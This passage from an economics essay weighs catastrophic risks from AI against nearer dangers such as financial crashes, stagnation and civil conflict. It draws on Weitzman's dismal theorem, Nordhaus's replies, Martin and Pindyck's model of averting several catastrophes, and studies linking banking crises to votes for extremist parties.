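Parfit replied to this with the example of a country that uses up its natural resources. Over two centuries, the policy changes who meets whom and when they have children, so eventually everyone alive owes their existence to it. None of them would have been better off under a more careful policy, because they would never have been born. Yet leaving them in poverty still seems wrong, so we apparently care how well the future goes, whoever lives in it. This counts against ignoring the future altogether, but it doesn't prove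 that an empty future is as bad as Bostrom's sum implies. The dispute matters less for extinction than it might, because extinction would also kill more than eight billion living people.

Bostrom's argument supports putting extinction first much better than it supports putting regression first. A famine that killed a billion people and set civilisation back 500 years would be a tiny loss compared with the $10^{16}$ future lives that extinction would prevent. Bostrom also classes permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe, alongside extinction. He prioritises avoiding permanent losses, and most regressions in the historical record were not permanent.

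### The dismal theorem

One argument for focusing on the worst outcomes does not depend on the interests of unborn people. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman argued that we know so little about extreme disasters that they can dominate any calculation of expected cost. This result became known as the dismal theorem.

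Suppose, for illustration, that consumption has a 1 per cent chance of halving. With a risk aversion of 3, each further halving makes the welfare loss at least four times as large. The expected loss is the welfare loss multiplied by its probability.

| Consumption falls to | Loss of welfare (arbitrary units) | Expected loss if each further halving is a twentieth as likely | Expected loss if each further halving is half as likely |
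|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 3 | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| 1/4 | 15 | 0.008 | 0.075 |
| 1/8 | 63 | 0.002 | 0.158 |
| 1/16 | 255 | 0.0003 | 0.319 |

An economist can safely ignore the rarest disasters if probabilities shrink quickly as disasters get worse. If they shrink slowly, the total expected loss grows without limit, and the answer depends on disasters that nobody has ever seen. Statisticians call this a fat-tailed distribution.

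Weitzman explained why we should expect fat tails. Set today's consumption at 1, and let $y$ be the logarithm of consumption in the distant future. The amount that people would give up today to have one more guaranteed unit then is

$$E[M] = \beta \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{-\gamma y} f(y)\, dy$$

where $\beta$ is the weight on future welfare, $\gamma$ is risk aversion and $f(y)$ is the probability density of $y$. If $y$ follows a bell curve and everyone knows how wide it is, the probability of a disaster shrinks faster than $e^{-\gamma y}$ grows, and the amount is finite.

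But people have to estimate the width from a limited number of observations, $n$. Averaging over all the widths that could have produced those observations gives a Student-t distribution:

$$f(y) \propto \left(1 + \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{n v}\right)^{-(n+k)/2}$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean, $v$ the variance in the data and $k$ the strength of people's prior knowledge. As $y$ falls, this density shrinks only as a power of $y$, while $e^{-\gamma y}$ grows exponentially. The exponential growth always outweighs the fall in density, so people would give up everything they have for a little more security. Collecting more data makes the tail thinner, but no finite amount thins it enough to change this result.

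Weitzman did not believe anyone would pay an infinite amount. To get a finite answer, he put a very large but finite value on the survival of civilisation, much as governments put a value on a life. The results depend heavily on that value, possibly more than on the discount rate that climate economists usually argue about. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the technical details.

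William Nordhaus, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on the economics of climate change, was not persuaded by Weitzman's argument. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he imagined a killer asteroid that we could deflect for $10 trillion. Under Weitzman's assumptions about welfare, we should pay even if the chance of a collision were $10^{-20}$ or far smaller. No society behaves this way, and it is hard to see why one should.

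The infinite result also disappears if there is a limit to how bad things can get. Nordhaus used 400,000 years of ice-core data to propose such a limit for global warming, at around 12°C for each doubling of carbon dioxide. Weitzman had already considered a physical limit and argued that the uncertainty about welfare would still be enormous, because nobody knows how much damage such temperatures would do. For AI, there is no comparable historical record from which to estimate a limit.

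Nordhaus then tested whether the tail in economic history was fat enough for the theorem to hold. He examined ten-year falls in output per head in 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. Output fell by at least 15 per cent in 11 per cent of the periods, and by more than half in about 1 per cent. Larger falls became rare quickly enough that, by his calculation, the theorem would hold only if risk aversion were at least 4, which he considered unusually high.

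This evidence is weaker for the most extreme cases. When Nordhaus used only falls of more than 70 per cent, he found a fatter tail. By his formula, a risk aversion of about 3.4 would be enough for the theorem to apply, which is within the range of 1 to 4 that Lucas considered normal. But the most extreme observations all come from Liberia, so they are weak evidence about the rest of the world. Nordhaus thought the theorem was a useful warning, and he listed "robotic enslavement" among the other dangers whose tails deserve attention.

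His most useful objection for AI is that the theorem does not include policies. If nothing can prevent the very worst outcome, its size should not affect what we do. Both sides of a decision can also have fat tails. A country that builds powerful AI might lose control of it, but a country that refuses to might lack a vaccine or a defence it turns out to need. If both choices have an unlimited expected loss, we cannot use the theorem to choose between them.

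### The case for the nearer dangers

In September 2026, some current and former Anthropic employees said publicly that AI might wipe out humanity. Duncan Weldon responded in the Clark Center Forum that few people can safely ignore the other risks of AI, whether or not they take extinction seriously. He added that a cynic could see why AI companies about to sell shares to the public might talk up the power of their technology.

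Crashes and slow growth are both more likely than a global catastrophe and likely to come sooner. Governments also know a good deal about handling crashes, but they have never had to control a superintelligent machine. About 4,000 American banks failed in 1933. Federal deposit insurance began the following January, and only about 60 failed in 1934. The government had also closed many of the weakest banks by then, but economists widely agree that insurance stopped depositors from panicking.

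People who want to address the nearer dangers first also distrust estimates of the chance of catastrophe. If one expert puts that chance at 5 per cent by 2050 and another at 0.1 per cent, their estimates could justify budgets that differ by a factor of 50. Asking the public for the same estimate in a different format can change their answers by a factor of thousands, so a finance ministry might reasonably refuse to use such numbers.

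Weitzman argued the opposite. He thought that, other things being equal, the vaguer the probability of an extreme disaster, the less safe it is to ignore. An official who considers the two experts equally credible should plan for the average of their estimates, 2.55 per cent, which is about half the higher estimate but 25 times the lower one. Treating the probability as zero would be more optimistic than either expert.

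This reply has limits, because anyone can invent a terrible threat and demand that we give it weight. A warning deserves weight if the threat could come about in a plausible way and there is some evidence that the early steps can happen. Several of the AI scenarios meet that standard, though their later steps are mostly untested.

The nearest danger should not necessarily get the most attention. A central bank can cut interest rates within days of a crash, but work on controlling AI may take years, and most of it has to be done before the disaster it is meant to prevent. Central banks and finance ministries already work full-time on recessions, so another million dollars may achieve more in a neglected field, if someone there knows how to spend it well. The record of deposit insurance strongly supports using proven remedies promptly, but it doesn't justify neglecting problems that have no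 remedy yet.

### Choosing between several dangers at once

Both sides assume that we can evaluate each danger separately and then rank them. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) showed that this can lead to the wrong decision.

In their simplest example, two catastrophes are certain to happen in the future, each will halve consumption, and risk aversion is 2. If there were only one catastrophe, people would give up 33 per cent of their consumption, now and in the future, to prevent it. With both coming, they would give up 40 per cent to prevent just one, because the other will leave them poorer and each dollar will matter more. But they would give up only 60 per cent to prevent both, less than the 80 per cent they would give up if the two separate amounts were added together.

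Suppose that each catastrophe costs 35 per cent of consumption to prevent. Preventing either one alone is worthwhile, because the benefit of 40 per cent exceeds the cost. But once people have paid to prevent one, preventing the other is worth only 33 per cent of what they have left, which is less than it costs. They should therefore prevent only one, even though the two catastrophes are identical.

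Martin and Pindyck derived a general rule. Let $w_i$ be the share of consumption that people would give up to prevent catastrophe $i$, and $\tau_i$ the share that prevention actually costs. Define

$$B_i = (1-w_i)^{1-\gamma} - 1, \qquad K_i = (1-\tau_i)^{1-\gamma} - 1$$

The best set of catastrophes to prevent, $S$, is the one that maximises

$$V = \frac{1 + \sum_{i \in S} B_i}{\prod_{i \in S} (1 + K_i)}$$

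The benefits add up, but the costs multiply. As a result, it can be a mistake to start with the most serious danger and work down the list. For example, suppose people would give up 50 per cent of consumption to prevent a war, and that prevention costs 33 per cent. They would give up 40 per cent to prevent a pandemic and 40 per cent to prevent a failure of the power grid, and each of these costs 22 per cent. With a risk aversion of 2, $V$ shows how much extra consumption would do people as much good:

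| What people prevent | Equivalent rise in consumption |
|---|---|
| Pandemic only | 30% |
| War only | 34% |
| War and pandemic | 39% |
| All three | 36% |
| Pandemic and grid failure | 42% |

Anyone who could prevent only one danger should choose the war, but the best plan for preventing more than one leaves it out. Many small dangers can create the same problem. In another of Martin and Pindyck's examples, society faces many identical threats, and preventing each is worth 2 per cent of consumption and costs 1.5 per cent. Society should prevent 17 of them if its risk aversion is 2, but only six if it is 4.

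These results depend on large costs and on a risk aversion above 1. With log utility, where risk aversion is exactly 1, people can judge each project separately. If preventing stagnation and preventing a collapse were each worth 20 per cent of consumption but cost only 2 per cent, both would clearly be worth doing. Most proposals for making AI safer or the economy more stable cost a few per cent of GDP at most, so a government can often do both without ranking them. The choice becomes hard when a policy is very expensive, for example if it means giving up most of the growth that AI could bring.

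Martin and Pindyck's main model also assumes that catastrophes are independent of one another, although they explain how to extend it to catastrophes that are connected. If crashes or stagnation made war and dictatorship more likely, preventing the milder outcome would be worth more than avoiding its direct harm alone.

### From bank failures to extremist votes

There is fairly good evidence that financial crises help extremist parties. *Going to Extremes* (Funke, Schularick and Trebesch, 2015) uses the results of 827 elections in 20 rich democracies between 1870 and 2014 and the dates of 103 banking crises. From 1919 on, the average vote for far-right parties rose from about 6 per cent in the five years before a crisis to about 10 per cent in the five years after. The far left did not gain in the same way.

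The effect is clearest after the Second World War, when far-right parties gained 3.8 percentage points. The estimate for the interwar years is larger but not statistically significant, partly because it depends heavily on Germany and Italy.

Funke and colleagues did not find similar changes after ordinary recessions, or even severe slumps without a banking crisis. In a shorter account, *The political aftermath of financial crises* (2015), they suggest that voters blame banking crises on greed and bad policy but see an oil shock or a war as more excusable. Bank rescues also anger people. Street protests more than double after a crisis, and parliaments split into more parties, which makes it harder to pass the laws needed for recovery.

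A crash in AI shares might not have these effects. Funke and colleagues count only crises with bank runs, heavy losses or government rescues, which excludes a crash like that of 2000 to 2002 that mainly hurt shareholders. An AI crash would meet their definition if it spread to the banks, and a public rescue of lenders to wealthy technology companies could be especially unpopular.

Most of the political effects fade within ten years. After the crisis of 2008, far-right parties gained votes in many of the 20 countries, but none of the countries became a dictatorship. Banking crises therefore often strengthen the far right but rarely lead to the loss of institutions.

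Germany in the early 1930s is the most important exception. In *Financial Crises and Political Radicalization* (2022), Doerr, Gissler and colleagues studied the failure of Danatbank, the country's second-largest bank, in July 1931. A textile company had hidden huge losses from speculation, and its unpaid loans equalled 80 per cent of the bank's equity. Depositors panicked, and the government closed the banks for three weeks.

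The researchers compared cities where many firms borrowed from Danatbank with cities where few did. Incomes fell by 14 per cent across all cities and by a further 7.8 percentage points in the exposed ones. Between September 1930 and July 1932, the Nazi vote grew by up to 2.9 points more in exposed cities than elsewhere. Exposed and unexposed cities had voted much alike before the bank failed, so the difference is unlikely to simply reflect where the bank did business.

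Hardship was only part of the reason for the Nazi gains. Dresdner Bank failed at the same time and did similar economic damage, but its failure did not produce the same surge in Nazi votes. Newspapers had singled out Danatbank and its Jewish manager, Jakob Goldschmidt, and Nazi propaganda presented the crisis as proof that Jews controlled finance. In towns with a history of anti-Semitism, Danatbank's presence added about 6 points to the Nazi gain. Exposed towns also attacked more synagogues in 1938 and deported more of their Jewish residents.

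Doerr and colleagues estimate that the 2.9 points were about 15 per cent of the average Nazi gain, so most of the gain would apparently have happened without exposure to Danatbank. But the comparison may understate the whole crisis's effect, because the bank closures and unemployment also hurt cities where Danatbank had no customers.

Even then, Hitler needed more than votes to become chancellor. The Nazi share fell from 37 to 33 per cent between July and November 1932, and President Hindenburg appointed him two months later on the advice of conservative politicians who expected to control him. The United States had a comparably severe slump and remained a democracy. The German case shows that a banking crisis can contribute to the worst kind of regression, and suggests that older prejudices and the choices of a few powerful people decide whether it does.

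### Lost income and civil war

Researchers have asked whether a fall in income causes civil war in poorer countries. In 2004, Edward Miguel, Shanker Satyanath and Ernest Sergenti used rainfall to study this in African countries, since drought reduces farm incomes and politicians can't cause it. They found that a five-percentage-point fall in growth raised the likelihood of conflict the following year by about half.

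Later studies of export prices cast doubt on this. Bazzi and Blattman (2014) found in *Economic Shocks and Conflict* that price shocks had no effect on new conflicts, even when the shocks were large and the countries fragile. Rising prices were, however, associated with slightly shorter and less deadly wars. In an earlier version of the paper, they suggested that errors and publication bias had probably distorted the whole literature.

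Part of the disagreement is about which prices are changing. *Do Commodity Price Shocks Cause Armed Conflict?* (Blair, Christensen and Rudkin, 2020) combined 46 natural experiments and found that price changes had no effect on conflict on average. But higher prices for farm products reduced conflict, while higher prices for oil and gas increased it. Farming employs many people, so when crops sell well, young men have something to lose by joining a militia. Oil production needs few workers, so a higher price mainly makes the oil more worth fighting over.

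Civil wars, the deadliest conflicts, still seemed to be an exception. Ciccone (2025), in *Agricultural Prices and the Onset of Civil War*, traced this to the way Bazzi and Blattman had calculated their price index. They weighted each product by its recent share of a country's exports, so the weights changed every year. If growing unrest makes farmers abandon coffee, coffee's weight falls, and the index no longer measures only world prices. Ciccone used the same data on 118 countries from 1957 to 2007 but kept the weights fixed, and found that a typical rise in farm prices reduced the chance of a civil war starting by about 30 per cent, for example from 2 per cent a year to 1.4 per cent.

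Ciccone's explanation is convincing, but it is recent, and other researchers may find problems with it. Food prices also affect buyers and sellers differently. IGC's *Food fights*, a summary of research on Africa, reports that higher world prices reduce large-scale fighting in farming areas but increase it in cities, where people have to buy their food.

None of these studies includes a rich country or a shock caused by AI. Still, an economy in which AI did most of the work would leave many people with less to lose by fighting, as a fall in crop prices does. It would also make control of the state more valuable, as a rise in oil prices does, because the government could tax the owners of a few very profitable machines. Lost jobs would therefore be most dangerous in poor countries with weak governments. In rich countries, pensions and unemployment benefits would reduce the danger for as long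 as governments kept paying them.

### Stagnation in a dangerous period

Slow growth could also lead to catastrophe by prolonging a dangerous stage of history. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill compares humanity to a climber on a cliff without ropes. A climber who stops halfway will eventually tire and fall. If technology had stopped advancing in the 1920s, people would have kept burning fossil fuels without developing modern solar panels or nuclear power.

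The longer stagnation delays effective defences against nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, the greater the total risk of catastrophe. If these threats together carry a 0.2 per cent chance of catastrophe each year, the total risk is about 10 per cent over 50 years and 63 per cent over 500 years.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and the economist Philip Trammell formalized this argument in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024). In their model, new technology can create danger, but as growth makes people richer, they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose by dying, so they spend more on safety. The yearly risk first rises and then falls. Faster growth can therefore reduce the total risk, even if it raises the yearly risk at first, because humanity gets through the dangerous years sooner.

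Getting through a dangerous stage faster reduces the risk from dangers that already exist. If the stage lasts 100 years and carries a yearly risk of 0.2 per cent, the total risk is 18 per cent, and halving the time cuts it to about 10 per cent. But some dangers come from taking a new step, such as switching on the first superintelligent system. Taking that step sooner does not make it safer, and makes it more dangerous if there is less time for testing. LEAP's experts seem to see AI largely as a danger of this kind, since they consider a catastrophe much more likely if progress is rapid.

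Aschenbrenner and Trammell accept that faster growth can increase total risk if speed itself is dangerous or governments choose bad policies. Both exceptions may apply to AI, given how little the world has spent on making it safe. Their argument is therefore a good reason to want faster progress in vaccines, clean energy and safety research, but a much weaker reason to want the most powerful AI systems sooner.

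### Policies that reduce one danger and increase another

These priorities conflict most clearly over whether to slow AI development. Suppose AI would permanently raise growth by one percentage point, and a pause delays this by ten years. With log utility and a 3 per cent discount rate, the delay is equivalent to losing 8.3 per cent of consumption. The pause is worthwhile if it cuts the chance of extinction by 2100 from 10 per cent to about 7.4 per cent or less. The reduction would have to be larger if AI would bring much faster growth or save many lives through better medicine.

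How people used the time would determine whether a pause reduced the risk that much. Ten years of safety research and negotiation might easily be enough. A pause in only one country might just let a less careful rival take the lead. It could also start a crash, since AI share prices depend on fast growth.

A crash would do harm, but it might also slow the race to build superintelligence, so preventing one can create another problem. If a government guaranteed the debts of data-centre companies, fewer lenders would fail and fewer people would lose their jobs. But the companies would keep building at full speed, and investors would take more risks because taxpayers were covering the losses.

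Restricting the best AI models to a few companies and security agencies would make it harder for terrorists to use them. It would also make it easier for a small group to seize power, and it would keep useful tools from firms that could raise productivity with them. Faster approval of medical AI and power stations would help against stagnation, but officials who get used to approving projects quickly may miss a dangerous one.

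### Policies that help against both

Some measures avoid these conflicts. If banks have to fund more of their lending with shareholders' money, a fall in AI shares is less likely to cause a banking crisis. Banking crises also help extremists more than other slumps do, so Funke and colleagues conclude that financial regulators have a large responsibility for political stability. Unemployment benefits support spending in a recession and give people less reason to follow a demagogue. Food reserves and backup power for water pumps would save lives whatever caused the disaster, though they would not raise growth.

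In July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed a four-sentence statement organised by Stanford's Digital Economy Lab. According to ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026), they wrote that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and far faster. They called on leaders to build the "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" needed to make AI complement people and benefit society. Yoshua Bengio, an AI pioneer who signed the statement, added that relying on market forces risked leaving most citizens behind.

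The four-sentence statement has impressively broad support, and some of its signatories worked at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. But it leaves out nearly everything that people disagree about. The passages that ABC News quotes mention lost jobs and higher living standards but not war or extinction, and someone who wants to pause AI could agree with them as easily as someone who wants to speed it up.

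"Stronger institutions" can also mean opposite things. A tax agency that used AI could send money to millions of laid-off workers within days, which would support the economy and calm public anger. A president could use the same agency to persecute opponents, as in Barak's scenario. The agency would help against both dangers only if independent courts and legislators could inspect its work and overrule it.
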